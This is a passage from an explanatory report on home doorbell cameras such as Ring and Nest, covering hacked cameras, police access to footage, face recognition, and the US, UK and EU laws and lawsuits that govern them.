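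If this works as Ring describes, an employee could no longer browse through months of bedroom recordings. But Ring is still introducing it gradually, and switching affects only new recordings. It also does not cover videos that customers donate to Ring or post in its neighbourhood app. Customers can instead choose end-to-end encryption, which blocks all access by Ring but disables several features. The section on technical safeguards covers this trade-off.

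### Intruders

A South Korean case shows how many homes a few intruders can reach. On 30 November 2025, police announced that they had caught four people who had hacked about 120,000 internet-connected cameras, according to Asia Business Daily's *120,000 IP Cameras Hacked and Footage Sold* (2025). The cameras were in businesses as well as homes. Two of the suspects edited the footage, including sexual material, and sold it to a website abroad for cryptocurrency. Financial News gives further figures:

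| Suspect | Cameras hacked | Videos made for sale | Payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | about 63,000 | 545 | about 35 million won (roughly $24,000) |
| B | about 70,000 | 648 | about 18 million won (roughly $12,000) |
| C | 15,000 | none known | none known |
| D | 136 | none known | none known |

The four totals add up to about 148,000, so the suspects presumably broke into some of the same cameras. A and B supplied 1,193 videos, about 62% of those that appeared on the site over the past year. That implies a total of about 1,900, with roughly 700 supplied by other people. The sellers earned around $30 a video, which is little compared with the harm they did.

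There was about one edited video for every hundred hacked cameras, so most of the people filmed probably never appeared on the site. They can't easily confirm this, however, and visitors to those homes may not even know there was a camera. Arresting the sellers does not remove copies that buyers have already downloaded, although police said they were also investigating buyers and viewers.

South Koreans were already wary of hidden cameras in public toilets, subway stations and motel rooms, as The Star's *120,000 home cameras were hacked for sexual videos, South Korean police say* (2025) notes. Somebody had planted those cameras, whereas the owners of the hacked home cameras had bought them themselves. Jo (2025), in *How IP cameras become South Korea's quiet privacy risk*, blames weak passwords, cheap devices and loose rules.

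The FTC's case against Ring also covered intruders, who got into the accounts of about 55,000 American customers between January 2019 and March 2020, often because people had reused passwords that thieves had stolen elsewhere. According to the complaint, the intruders are known to have opened videos, live pictures or profiles, or taken some other invasive step, in at least 910 of these accounts, involving about 1,250 devices. The FTC's announcement gives the impression that they did so in all 55,000. It is unclear how many videos anyone watched in the other accounts.

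Intruders seemed to look for the most private rooms. About 40% of the 1,250 devices were models that Ring marketed for indoor use, even though these made up a fairly small part of its range. In at least 20 cases the intruder kept access for more than a month. Some intruders used the cameras to shout racist abuse at children, and to proposition and threaten an 87-year-old woman in an assisted living facility. One girl became so afraid of the bedroom she shared with her siblings that she needed therapy. Many of the people who heard the intruders had never chosen a password for the camera and couldn't change it.

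### When police go to the company

Police who want the nanny's clip can ask Ring or the owner for it. Ring explains in its guidelines for police what it will hand over and when. The table also covers requests made directly to owners.

| Method | What police can get | Who decides | When the owner finds out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subpoena | Account details such as name, address and billing | Usually no judge reviews it | Before disclosure, with exceptions |
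| Search warrant | Videos and account details | A judge | Before disclosure, with exceptions |
| Emergency request, where someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury | Videos | Ring | After disclosure, with exceptions |
| Request to owners in Ring's app | Whatever the owner chooses to send | The owner | When police make the request |

Ring does not promise to notify other people in the videos in any of these cases. The owner might have a chance to object before Ring complies with a warrant, but a nanny who appears in every clip would not.

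Ring says it resists requests that are too broad, such as a subpoena for the location of every Ring device in a city. Its record suggests it does turn some requests down. In 2019, it handed over at least some data in response to 423 of 536 search warrants (79%) and 70 of 162 subpoenas (43%), according to its *Law Enforcement Information Requests* (2020). Legal demands to Ring rose by 65% in 2021, according to IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, and search warrants made up more than 85% of them.

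Emergency requests seem to be much rarer. Amazon told Senator Markey in 2022 that Ring had released videos in response to them 11 times so far that year. They still worry critics, because no judge checks them beforehand and the company has to take the officer's account of the danger largely on trust. But getting a warrant takes time, and the delay could endanger someone who has been kidnapped.

TAKE should limit what police can get from Ring. For customers who have TAKE, Ring says it can provide only "non-video information". However, Gizmodo's *Ring Says Its New Encryption System Could Make It Harder for Police* reports that, according to a spokesperson, Ring would also supply the encrypted video files, which are of little use without the keys. Ring has its own copy of the keys for the first 24 hours, but the policy, as Gizmodo quotes it, makes no exception for that period. Police can still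 ask the owner for the clip or try to get it from her phone.

### What the Nest recovery shows about deletion

According to Ring's guidelines, the company can access videos only if the owner had a subscription when the camera recorded them. In February 2026, a case involving a Google doorbell raised questions about what such statements mean.

Nancy Guthrie, the 84-year-old mother of the American television presenter Savannah Guthrie, disappeared from her home near Tucson, Arizona, on 1 February. Somebody had removed her Nest doorbell. The county sheriff said the doorbell's software had detected movement that night, but no video existed because she had no paid subscription and newer data had overwritten the recording. On 10 February the FBI released video of a masked, armed person at her door. According to The Public's Radio (2026), the FBI's director, Kash Patel, said investigators had recovered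 it from "residual data located in backend systems". In a statement quoted by TechRadar, the FBI credited work with "private sector partners", and Fortune (2026) reports that Google recovered the video.

Google's *Delete video history and snapshots* tells customers without a subscription that their camera saves up to six hours of activity, or three on older models, before it "expires and is deleted". Investigators recovered this clip days after any such limit. The apparent contradiction makes more sense when one looks at what usually happens to a deleted file:

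1. The clip disappears from the owner's app, so she can no longer watch it.
2. The company's systems treat the space it occupied as free, but the data may still be there.
3. Other data eventually overwrites it. Jim Jones, who directs the digital forensics programme at George Mason University, told The Public's Radio that only then is it gone for good.

"Deleted" may mean only the first of these, though a customer would naturally take it to mean the last. The time between them can vary a great deal, and companies seldom tell customers how long it might be. Mozilla Foundation's *Ring Doorbell Pro Privacy Review* is unusual in giving a figure. It cites Ring's privacy policy, under which deleted recordings may stay on Ring's systems for up to 72 hours.

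An owner who declines a subscription because she doesn't want a company to keep her videos can't assume that the company never receives them. Jones thought that Google's cloud had probably received the clip whether or not the camera's owner was paying. An owner who tells a courier that "it doesn't save anything" may therefore be honestly mistaken. The case does not show that Google secretly keeps everything, however. If Google did, the recovery would probably not have taken investigators days, and Patel did not explain how they did it.

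Most people would be glad that somebody recovered this video. If the camera had used encryption like TAKE, the company might have been unable to read the video after a day, and investigators would have needed a key held by the missing woman. She vanished without her phone, so they might have had it but been unable to unlock it. Encryption that protects recordings from curious employees and careless police can also block a search that nearly everyone supports. As of 1 November 2026, police had still not named a main suspect, according to CP24's *Authorities rule out new ransom note as not credible* (2026).

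### Asking owners instead

Police often find it easier to ask an owner for a video than to get a warrant. Ring has built, dropped and rebuilt systems that help police make these requests.

| Arrangement | What it was for | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| Request for Assistance | Police asked owners near an incident for videos through Ring's Neighbors app | Ring removed it in January 2024 |
| Axon, which makes Tasers and police body cameras | Police request videos through Axon, which checks the requests and stores what owners send | Announced in April 2025, launched that September and still running in August 2026 |
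| Flock Safety, which runs a network of number-plate cameras for police | Would have let police who use Flock send requests to Ring owners | Announced in October 2025 and cancelled on 12 February 2026, before launch |

More than 2,000 American police agencies had joined the original system by 2022, according to Biometric Update's *The fight over Ring's new facial recognition feature*. In 2019, Gizmodo reported that Ring gave police departments talking points and press release templates, which made it hard to tell police advice from Ring's advertising. When Ring let police request video from users again, Tom's Guide's *Ring backtracks, lets cops once again request video from your doorbell* called the move a reversal.

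Under the current system, Community Requests, only verified agencies that use Axon's evidence system can ask owners for video, according to Ring (2025). Owners can ignore the requests, which are all public. Refusing is probably easier in an app than with an officer at the door. Bystanders can also see from the requests that police wanted video from a particular street at a particular time, which they wouldn't learn from a warrant.

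The owner's freedom to refuse does not protect the other people in her videos. A clip of the street that she sends to police may also show her neighbour's teenage son, even if he had nothing to do with the incident. WBUR (2025) reports that, according to Ring, Axon stores all the footage that police obtain this way. A record of his movements can therefore end up in a police evidence system without a warrant or his knowledge.

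The Flock plan drew more opposition because of what Flock already does. By September 2026 it had more than 120,000 cameras across the United States, which record the plate, make and colour of passing vehicles, according to *U.S. Senators raise privacy alarms over nationwide AI camera network* (Figueroa, 2026). Police agencies that contract with the company can search the records without a warrant. At a Senate hearing, a woman described being wrongly arrested over a fatal crash after a Flock camera photographed her car three miles away. The Washington Post had also documented officers using the system to stalk former girlfriends. Critics worried that a link with Ring would connect this network to cameras at people's front doors.

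Ring (2026) said the plan ended because the integration would have needed more time and resources than expected, and that Flock had never received any Ring customer's video. Flock Safety's *An Update on Ring Partnership* (2026) mentions discussions with customers and public officials about accountability. Neither explanation fully accounts for the timing of the announcement, which came days after a Ring advertisement provoked a public backlash.

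### Search Party and the Super Bowl advertisement

In October 2025, Ring launched Search Party, a feature that looks for lost dogs. Someone who has lost a dog posts its picture in the Ring app, and software checks recordings from nearby outdoor cameras that have the feature switched on. If it finds a possible match, the camera's owner gets an alert and can decide whether to share the clip. Ring promoted the feature with a 30-second advertisement during the Super Bowl in February 2026.

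Many viewers seem to have thought less about the dog than about what else the cameras could find. EFF said Ring might one day combine neighbourhood searches with the face recognition it already sells (reproduced in beSpacific's *No One, Including Our Furry Friends, Will Be Safer*, 2026). Representative Raja Krishnamoorthi (2026), an Illinois Democrat, wrote to Ring that the feature amounted to a round-the-clock surveillance network with only passive consent from owners. He asked whether it could identify people and how Ring responds to requests from immigration authorities, among others.

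Ring needs owners' agreement to share a clip but not to search their recordings, and much of the argument is about this difference. Search Party is on by default for outdoor cameras that save video to the cloud, and switching it off takes five or six steps in the app, so some owners must be taking part without knowing it. The default suits a company that wants many cameras to join, since a search for a lost dog works badly if only a few houses nearby take part. It also creates a searchable network before most people have thought about whether they want one.

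Searching home camera footage for lost dogs does little harm in itself. A clip of a found dog may also show the person who took it in, or somebody else's children in the background, but the camera's owner can look at the clip before sharing it.

An email that Ring's founder, Jamie Siminoff, sent to staff soon after Search Party launched supported the worry about future uses. In the email, which 404 Media obtained, Siminoff described the feature as "first for finding dogs". According to the longer extract in TechRadar's *Ring says its leaked plan to 'zero out crime in neighborhoods'*, he could now see a future in which Ring was able to "zero out crime in neighborhoods". Ring replied that his remarks concerned the broad, long-term potential of features that customers control. Ring also said, according to Android Authority, that Search Party looks only for lost pets and uses no human biometrics.

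Ring's reply is probably accurate about the current product, but the email shows that the founder saw the same potential in the network as his critics did and was much more enthusiastic about it.

### Whether Ring could search for one face

Before the launch of Familiar Faces, EFF asked Ring whether it could, if police compelled it to, identify every camera that had seen a given person's face. EFF also asked whether Amazon had discussed this with police. Ring answered both questions with one word, "No."

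Critics reply that the company could build such a search. According to Biometric Update, they see little technical difference between searching a network of cameras for a dog and searching it for a person, and they say Ring could change the policies that separate the two. Amazon says it has no plans for a system that would let police search faces in bulk, but it hasn't ruled out developing one.

The critics seem right about the technology. Ring already keeps face templates on its own servers for each household that has turned on the feature. To search for a wanted person, it would need to compute one template from a photograph and compare it with the templates in every library. The difficulty would be false matches. With $L$ libraries of $n$ templates each and a false match rate of FMR, the expected number of wrong hits is:

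$$E = L \times n \times \text{FMR}$$

With 50 faces in each library, and assuming a million households nationwide or 2,000 in one town, the results would be:

| Assumed false match rate | Wrong hits in a national search | Wrong hits in one town |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 10 |
| 0.0001% | 50 | 0.1 |

A national search with a mediocre algorithm would flag thousands of innocent people. A search of one town with a good algorithm would produce hardly any wrong matches, and investigators would be more likely to want that kind of search. A few wrong matches may even be more dangerous than thousands, because police might take each one seriously.

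Ring's "No" therefore applies mainly to 2025. People would have more reliable protection if Ring did not have the templates, which is a reason to keep face data on the camera, as Google's newer models do, or to delete unmatched faces at once.

### Whether cameras reduce or solve crime

Owners and police accept these risks because they expect the cameras to prevent crimes or catch offenders, but the evidence that cameras do either is weaker than the advertising suggests.

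The best research on crime prevention concerns public cameras. A 2019 review of 40 years of CCTV research, by the criminologist Eric Piza and colleagues, found that crime fell by about 13% in areas with cameras compared with similar areas without them. The effects were clearest in car parks, but crime also fell in residential areas. These were mostly organised schemes, some with operators watching the screens, so the results may not apply to a street where a quarter of the houses have a doorbell camera.

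The best-known figure for the effect of video doorbells on burglary is a 55% fall in a Los Angeles neighbourhood after a trial that Ring ran with the city's police in 2015. MIT Technology Review examined police data three years later and could not confirm the claim. Small trials are easy to misread because burglary numbers in one neighbourhood go up and down anyway. A neighbourhood that averages nine burglaries a year would by chance have four or fewer, a fall of at least 55%, in about one year in 18. If a company ran several trials and publicised the best result, it could report such a fall even if its doorbells prevented no burglaries.

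Evidence that cameras help to solve crimes consists mainly of individual cases. Ring cites a shooting near Brown University in Rhode Island in December 2025. Police posted a Community Request, and within hours seven neighbours had shared 168 videos. According to the company, one video identified a new key witness, who helped police find the suspect's car and solve the case. This is the kind of benefit that supporters have in mind, but Ring chose the example, and the other 167 videos presumably showed mostly people with no connection to the shooting.

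In 2020, NBC News contacted 40 police departments that had partnerships with Ring. Thirteen said the videos had led to no arrests, 13 said they had led to some, and most of the rest didn't know. When police don't count the results, neither they nor their critics can show whether the partnerships work.

Video can also be useful without leading to an arrest, for example by ruling out a suspect or settling an insurance claim. In the Guthrie case, it showed investigators that a masked, armed person had come to the door, but nine months later they were still appealing for tips. Home cameras seem to help greatly in some serious cases, but they probably have little or no effect on the amount of crime.

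### Who looks suspicious to the neighbours

Ring's Neighbors app lets people post videos of anything that worries them, so a man who rings the wrong doorbell may have his face shown to the neighbours. In 2019 the technology site Motherboard reviewed more than 100 posts from the app over two months and found that most of the people users reported as suspicious were people of colour. The sample was small and local, and Motherboard had no figures on who had walked past the cameras, so the finding doesn't show how biased users were. But it fits what many Black and Asian residents describe, and a person wrongly reported can come to harm if somebody calls the police.

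Artificial intelligence could make this better or worse. A description such as "person leaving package on porch" might calm a nervous owner who would otherwise have seen a stranger at the door. But Jain and colleagues' tests with Ring videos suggest that software can also pass on the same prejudice while appearing neutral.

The design of an app can also reduce profiling. In 2016 Nextdoor, another neighbourhood network, changed its crime-reporting form so that anyone who mentioned a person's race also had to give other details, such as clothing. The company said that posts involving racial profiling fell by about 75%. That figure is its own count, but the idea is easy to implement and makes sense, because a neighbour who has to describe what someone was doing may realise that the person was doing nothing suspicious.

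## What the law requires of owners and manufacturers

A courier who objects to a doorbell scanning his face could blame the owner who turned on recognition or the company whose servers do the scanning. American privacy laws mostly regulate the company rather than the owner. In Britain and the European Union, the same rules can apply to both, but the owner is exempt if her recording stays within her own household.

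### Who is responsible for a scan

European and British data protection law places most duties on the "controller", whoever decides why and how to use personal data. A company that only handles data on somebody else's instructions is a "processor" and has fewer duties. The distinction is less clear for a Ring doorbell with face recognition. The owner decides whether to use recognition at her door and which faces to name, while Ring decides how strict the match threshold is and whether, and for how long, its servers store unmatched faces.

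In 2019 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a fashion retailer with Facebook's "Like" button on its website shared responsibility for collecting visitors' data and sending it to Facebook. The retailer didn't need access to the data to be responsible. By the same reasoning, an owner and Ring could be jointly responsible for scanning a courier, although the case didn't involve homes.

Some American states use the same idea. EFF reads Colorado's privacy law as requiring consent from any company that decides, alone or with others, how to process biometric data. Before the launch, EFF asked Ring whether it would offer face recognition in the 16 or so states that require opt-in consent for sensitive data. Ring (2025) replied by describing how it expects its customers to use its products.

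### Illinois

The United States has no general federal privacy law. The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive practices, as it did against Ring in 2023, but states make most of the rules on face recognition.

Illinois passed the strictest state biometric privacy law, the Biometric Information Privacy Act, in 2008. Before collecting a scan of someone's face geometry, a company must tell that person in writing what it is collecting, why, and for how long. It must also get a written release, which can be signed electronically. It has to publish its retention policy and destroy the data once it has served its purpose or within three years of the person's last contact with the company, whichever comes first. The Act excludes photographs, so it doesn't cover ordinary doorbell video, but it almost certainly covers face templates.

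People can sue under the Act themselves. In 2019 the Illinois Supreme Court let a mother sue an amusement park that had taken her 14-year-old son's thumbprint, and held that she didn't have to show any harm beyond the violation itself. A courier would therefore not need to prove that anyone had misused his face template.

In 2023 the same court ruled that every scan was a separate violation, so a courier who came to one door 200 times could in theory have claimed $200,000 in damages. The legislature limited damages in August 2024. According to Reed Smith's *The Clay Decision*, a person can now recover $1,000 for a negligent violation or up to $5,000 for an intentional one, regardless of the number of scans. In April 2026 a federal appeals court applied the new limit to cases already pending in 2024. It reasoned that the amendment changed only the remedy, not what counts as a violation, according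 to the Illinois State Bar Association's *Clay v. Union Pacific Railroad Company*.

Even with the limit, violations can be expensive for a company with millions of cameras. If Ring scanned a million people in Illinois without a written release, damages could reach $1 billion even for negligence. That probably explains why Ring doesn't offer the feature there.

The Act might reach owners too, because it applies to any "private entity". The text published by the Illinois General Assembly defines that term to include "any individual" as well as companies and associations. A hobbyist in Chicago who ran his own recognition software on a doorbell would seem to need a release from every visitor and a published retention policy. The well-known cases have all been against companies, and lawyers have little reason to sue a householder for $1,000.

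Where the template is stored can affect whether the company is liable. In 2022 an Illinois appeal court rejected a claim over Apple's Face ID and Touch ID. It held that Apple had neither collected nor possessed the data, which stayed on users' own devices and under their control. Google could make a similar argument about its newer Nest cameras, which keep face data in the camera's memory. But Apple's users had scanned themselves on devices they controlled, while a courier has no control over a stranger's doorbell. Google does not offer face recognition on these cameras in Illinois.

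IAPP reported that a judge had allowed an earlier case against Ring under Illinois law to proceed. The plaintiffs did not own Ring doorbells and said the company had collected their face data without consent.

### Texas and Portland

Texas also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures face geometry for a commercial purpose, though the consent doesn't have to be in writing. An owner who uses face recognition to see who is at her door has no commercial purpose, so the law applies to the manufacturer instead. Only the state's attorney general can sue, for up to $25,000 per violation.

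The Texas attorney general used this power to sue Google, alleging among other things that its Nest cameras captured the face geometry of "any Texan who happens to come into view". Google paid $1.375 billion to settle the suit, according to EFF. The settlement also covered other practices and established no legal rule, but it gives manufacturers a good idea of what a dispute over bystanders might cost.

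Ring does not offer face recognition in Portland, Oregon, even though the city's ordinance does not cover private homes. The ordinance, in force since 2021, forbids private organisations to use face recognition in places open to the public, such as shops and hotels. Ring seems to be acting out of caution, since some of its cameras are at businesses and it would be easier to switch the feature off for the whole city than to check what kind of building each camera is on.

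Manufacturers differ on where they restrict face recognition. Alarm.com's *Familiar Face Analytics* help page lists the same three American places as Ring, which also excludes Quebec. Wyze bars its version in Illinois and offers only "limited functionality" in ten other places, including Texas, California, Washington state and Virginia. Wyze therefore treats Virginia law as a reason to limit the feature, while Ring offers the full feature there.

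Protection is patchier elsewhere. Washington passed a biometric law in 2017 that, according to EFF, the state has never enforced, and a stronger one in 2023 that lets individuals sue. At least 16 states have general privacy laws, which often require opt-in consent for biometric data. Under many of these laws, only state regulators can bring a case, which EFF attributes partly to lobbying by Amazon.

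### The lawsuit against Amazon

Charles Sigwalt, a Virginia resident, sued Amazon and Ring in federal court in Washington state on 1 June 2026. Hecht Partners' *Class Action Complaint* (2026) alleges that Ring's Familiar Faces feature scanned him without his knowledge when he visited the homes of friends and relatives, and that Ring still has his face template. His lawyers propose to represent everyone in the United States whose face data the feature collected, with a separate group for Virginians.

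None of Sigwalt's six claims rests on a law written specifically for face recognition. The last column below gives the likely difficulty with each.

| Claim | What Sigwalt alleges | Likely difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia's consumer protection law | Ring took sensitive data without consent, also breaking the state's privacy act | He bought nothing from Ring, and individuals can't sue under the privacy act |
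| Virginia's law on using a person's name or picture | Ring used his face for trade without written consent | A court may not regard a template as a picture, or this as the kind of use the law means |
| Virginia's Computer Crimes Act | Ring examined identifying information without authority | Ring was using its own system with the camera owner's permission |
| Intrusion upon seclusion | Secret scanning was highly offensive | Virginia's highest court has ruled out this type of claim, and anyone can see a visitor on a porch |
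| Negligence | Ring had a duty not to collect his face data without consent | He has to show that the duty existed and that he suffered harm |
| Unjust enrichment | Ring profited from his data without paying him | He has to show what Ring gained from his face in particular |

The privacy act requires consent for biometric data, but its definition of that data excludes photographs, video recordings and data generated from them. Ring could argue that a face template is data generated from a video. Sigwalt's lawyers state that the definition covers Ring's face data but don't discuss this exclusion.

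Other parts of the complaint vary in strength. The lawyers value a person's face data at $20 to $134, citing websites of companies that sell identity-checking services, but those figures concern savings and fraud prevention. They also allege that Ring's stated deletion periods appear to be untrue because a customer can cancel a subscription and later resume recognition with the saved profiles. But a customer who returns within 180 days could do this even if the stated periods are accurate. Their criticism that Ring has no established policy on scanning children who walk past seems stronger, since a child can't consent and a camera can't easily tell whether a passerby is 12.

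The plaintiffs filed an amended complaint within about a week, according to MLex's *Plaintiffs file amended US privacy claims over Amazon Ring* (2026). The case is now called Ortega v. Amazon.com, according to Hagens Berman, a law firm for the plaintiffs. Baird Holm's *Doorbell Cameras in Court* (2026) lists a claim under a California consumer law, so the plaintiffs no longer rely only on Virginia's statutes. California is more promising for them because its courts accept claims for intrusion upon seclusion.

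### Amazon's answer

In September 2026, Amazon and Ring asked the court to dismiss the case. They argue that the plaintiffs haven't shown that Ring processed their own faces, and that the plaintiffs can't use broader state laws to create biometric claims that lawmakers did not authorise (Kimery, 2026, *Amazon and Ring seek dismissal of Familiar Faces biometric privacy lawsuit*).

The first argument exploits something the plaintiffs are complaining about, which is that bystanders can't tell when a doorbell scans them. American federal courts hear only people who have been injured themselves, so it isn't enough that Ring must have scanned somebody. Suppose that 4.5% of homes have a doorbell with face recognition switched on, the rough guess used earlier for the courier. The chance that at least one of $n$ homes a person visits has scanned him is:

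$$P = 1 - (1 - 0.045)^n$$

The chance is 37% for 10 homes, 60% for 20 and 90% for 50. These figures cover all brands, so the chance for Ring alone is lower. A class of millions would include many people whom Ring has scanned, but most of them couldn't prove it individually.

Sigwalt could ask the friends he visited to look for his face in their libraries, but a passer-by has nobody to ask. Amazon could check for a plaintiff's face by comparing a photograph with every library on its servers, but that is close to the search Ring told EFF it could not carry out for police. The court would be asking Amazon to build a more intrusive tool to find out whether the existing one had violated the plaintiff's privacy.

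The second argument is fairly strong in Virginia. When a legislature requires consent for biometric data and leaves enforcement to the attorney general, a court may hesitate to let individuals enforce the same duty through a different legal claim. The plaintiffs' best reply is that general laws on privacy and unfair trading exist partly to deal with practices that lawmakers haven't specifically addressed. In the Alexa litigation, the same court's *Order Granting in Part Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment* (US District Court for the Western District of Washington, 2026) already distinguishes people who registered a device from those who live with a device that someone else registered.

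As of early November 2026, no court had tested the allegations against Amazon or Google, certified a class or found either company liable, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Face on File* (2026).

### The lawsuits against Google

Three similar suits against Google are now one case, In re Nest Privacy Litigation, in federal court in California. Eight Virginia residents filed the first, Fennessy v. Google, on 29 June 2026. Trevino followed on 1 July and Miller on 17 July, and Judge Edward Davila combined them on 4 September. *Google Nest Facial Recognition Lawsuits Over Familiar Faces* (Levine, 2026) gives 19 October as the plaintiffs' deadline for a joint complaint, and SmarterArticles gives 1 December as the date for Google's response. Baird Holm describes another suit by Virginians, Morgan v. Google, which is not among the three Levine lists.

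The plaintiffs allege that Nest cameras scan every face in view, including children's, and keep images of strangers whether or not they match anyone. In Fennessy, the plaintiffs say they have never bought a Nest product or accepted Google's terms, and merely walk past houses with Nest cameras. They say they can't identify the devices that scanned them because Google made this "virtually impossible". Amazon later objected in its own case that the plaintiffs had not identified the devices.

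Trevino, who lives in California, relies partly on the right to privacy in the state's constitution, which applies to private companies as well as the government. She still has to show a serious invasion of privacy. Google can argue that people on a public pavement expect to be seen, and she can reply that being seen by a neighbour is different from having a company measure her face. Where the data is stored also matters more here than in the Amazon case, because newer Nest cameras keep the face library in the owner's house.

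### The household exemption

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies in principle to anyone who records identifiable people. It exempts an individual's "purely personal or household activity", and the UK kept this exemption after leaving the EU. Without the exemption, a father filming his daughter's birthday would have to comply with the GDPR.

The leading case on home cameras concerns František Ryneš, a Czech man who fixed a camera under the eaves of his home after repeated attacks on it. The camera recorded the entrance to his home, the public footpath and the entrance to the house opposite. In October 2007 someone broke one of his windows with a catapult, and police used the recording to identify two suspects. One of them complained that Ryneš had filmed him unlawfully, and the Czech regulator agreed.

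In December 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that the exemption didn't cover Ryneš. It read the word "purely" strictly and held that a camera covering even part of a public space points outwards from the owner's private setting. Such cameras can still be legal. The court noted that the law also takes account of an owner's legitimate interest in protecting his property, health and family. Ryneš was responsible for his recordings and had to be able to justify them.

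The GDPR's household exemption covers only the individual. A recital to the GDPR, an introductory passage that guides its interpretation, says that the law still applies to companies that provide the means of processing personal data for household activities. Ring therefore can't rely on the exemption just because its customer can.

### Neighbours in Oxfordshire

In October 2021, a county court judge in Oxford, England, decided Fairhurst v Woodard, a case involving a Ring doorbell. Jon Woodard had installed the doorbell and other devices, including a camera overlooking a driveway, after thieves tried to steal his car. His neighbour Mary Fairhurst said that they recorded her coming and going, and that he responded aggressively when she objected. The judge found that he had misled her about the cameras, harassed her and broken data protection law.

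In *Fairhurst v Woodard*, the judge found the doorbell's video acceptable because it would usually catch Fairhurst only incidentally as she walked past, and Woodard had a real interest in protecting his home. But she ruled against the driveway camera because it recorded Fairhurst's property and parking space.

The audio was a bigger problem than the video because the devices could pick up conversations well beyond the area they filmed, from people who might not know a camera was there. The judge thought the audio was excessive because Woodard could have prevented crime with something less intrusive.

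A county court decision doesn't bind other judges, and Woodard's behaviour clearly counted against him. Fairhurst lost her separate claim in nuisance, the law that protects people's enjoyment of their land, because the courts at that time didn't accept that overlooking someone could be a nuisance. In 2023 the UK Supreme Court ruled that it can be, in a case about flats beside the Tate Modern gallery's viewing platform. Someone whose neighbour points a camera at her windows might therefore have a stronger claim now, though a doorbell camera that films part of her gate is much less intrusive than thousands of tourists looking into her living room.

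### What regulators tell owners and manufacturers

The UK data protection regulator, long known as the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), applies the Ryneš approach in its guidance on home cameras. An owner who films only inside her own boundary has no data protection duties. If the camera reaches the pavement or a neighbour's garden, she should have a clear reason for it, put up a sign, avoid recording sound where she can, and delete footage regularly. She also has to respond, usually within a month, when someone asks for a copy of footage showing them.

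The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO) can do little about an individual neighbour's camera, which leaves most disputes to the people involved. In Fairhurst v Woodard (2021), Mary Fairhurst won a claim against her neighbour over his cameras, but few people would sue over a doorbell camera.

France's regulator is stricter than the UK's, and tells private individuals that they may film only their own property and not the public street. A camera angle that a sign and a good reason would justify in the UK could break the rules in France.

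Manufacturers face more demanding rules. In June 2025 the ICO published draft guidance for makers of connected products such as smart speakers, asking them to collect no more than a product needs, explain what they collect and make deletion easy. Since April 2024, a separate British law has banned universal default passwords on consumer devices and required sellers to state how long they will provide security updates. The law addresses one of the weaknesses behind the South Korean camera hacks but doesn't restrict what an owner records.

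### Face recognition at British doors

In the UK, a face template used to identify someone is "special category" data, which the law forbids organisations to process unless an exception applies. For a doorbell that recognises faces, the only realistic exception is explicit consent.

EU regulators considered almost the same situation in their 2020 guidelines on video cameras. A hotel wants software to alert the manager when a VIP arrives, and the VIPs have all agreed. They concluded that this would still be unlawful unless every other guest whose face the system scanned had also agreed. The guidelines don't bind British courts, but the relevant wording of UK and EU law is nearly identical. On this reasoning, the consent of everyone in the owner's library of named faces wouldn't make it lawful to scan the courier.

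Ring could reply that it acts only on the owner's instructions, and that she is exempt because the camera recognises faces only within a few metres, often inside her boundary. The distance argument might well exempt an owner with a long front path, but probably not one whose terraced house opens onto the pavement. It is less convincing for Ring, which designed the face library and set the deletion periods.

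The camera adds a stranger's face to the library before the owner can ask for his consent. This weakens any argument that Ring has made consent possible through its app, which, according to the Ring UK announcement, gives owners "prompts and information" on getting explicit consent from visitors. The same problem applies to the warning on Ring's UK help page about children and vulnerable people, whose consent is subject to particular conditions. Neither Ryneš nor Fairhurst involved face recognition, so a court or regulator would have to decide the point for itself, but Ring's position looks harder to defend in Britain than in Virginia.

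### What the EU's AI Act leaves out

The EU's AI Act doesn't apply to the UK, but it affects manufacturers that sell across Europe. It regulates suppliers of AI systems and their users, calling the users "deployers". Someone who uses AI in a purely personal, non-professional activity isn't a deployer, so an owner with a face-recognising doorbell has no duties under the Act.

The EU's AI Act classes systems that identify people at a distance, without their active involvement, as high-risk. This seems to include doorbells that identify visitors, in which case their manufacturers would have to assess risks, test accuracy and keep technical records. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to as late as December 2027.

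The Act's personal exemption is broader than the GDPR's because it doesn't depend on whether the camera faces the street. An owner whose camera faces the street could therefore be responsible for her recordings under the GDPR but have no duties under the Act.

### One doorbell in three places

Suppose an owner installs the same Ring doorbell beside a front door that opens onto the pavement, first in Illinois, then in Virginia, then in England. The doorbell records video and sound, and she wants it to recognise faces.

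| | Illinois | Virginia | England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does Ring offer face recognition? | No | Yes | Yes, since April 2026 |
| What consent does the law require for face templates? | A written release from each person | Opt-in consent for biometric data, though the definition may not cover templates made from video | In practice, explicit consent from each person |
| Does that law apply to the owner? | Possibly, if she runs the recognition herself | No, it covers businesses that handle many people's data | Yes, because the camera covers the pavement |
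| Can a courier sue over a scan? | Yes, for $1,000 or up to $5,000 | Not under the privacy act, which also excludes people acting as workers | Yes, but he would have to show damage or distress |
| Ordinary video of the pavement | Generally allowed | Generally allowed | Allowed with a good reason and proper notice |
| Sound of two passers-by talking | Risky if the conversation is private and the recording secret | Risky if the conversation is private and neither agreed | Hard to justify after Fairhurst |

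Illinois law gives the courier the best remedy, so Ring does not scan him there. Virginia law gives him little, so he depends on the courts accepting general claims like Sigwalt's. England has strong rules, but group claims there are difficult. In 2021 the UK Supreme Court blocked a claim against Google on behalf of about four million iPhone users because it sought the same sum for everyone without proof of individual damage. A courier would have to sue for his own distress, and the damages for one scan would hardly cover the cost of a lawyer.

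Companies seem to respond more to what a law is likely to cost them than to how strict it is. Ring launched face recognition in Britain despite a rule requiring explicit consent, but kept it out of Illinois because the company could owe a thousand dollars per face there.

### Recording the people who live there

Many of these rules no longer apply if the owner moves the camera from the front door to the kitchen. In England the household exemption covers a woman who films her own family in her own home, so her partner or teenage son can't use data protection law against her. The ICO has no power to make her take the camera down. The AI Act exempts someone doing the same in France or Germany for similar reasons. Jordan's law has a comparable gap.

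American law restricts indoor video just as little. A silent camera in a living room is legal in most states, even if a nanny works there and hasn't been told about it. Sound gets more protection under federal wiretapping law. An owner who is away generally can't record a private conversation between two people at home unless at least one of them agrees, and some states require everyone in the conversation to agree. Some American courts have let a parent consent on behalf of a young child, which again raises the problem that the person consenting is the person who wants the recording.

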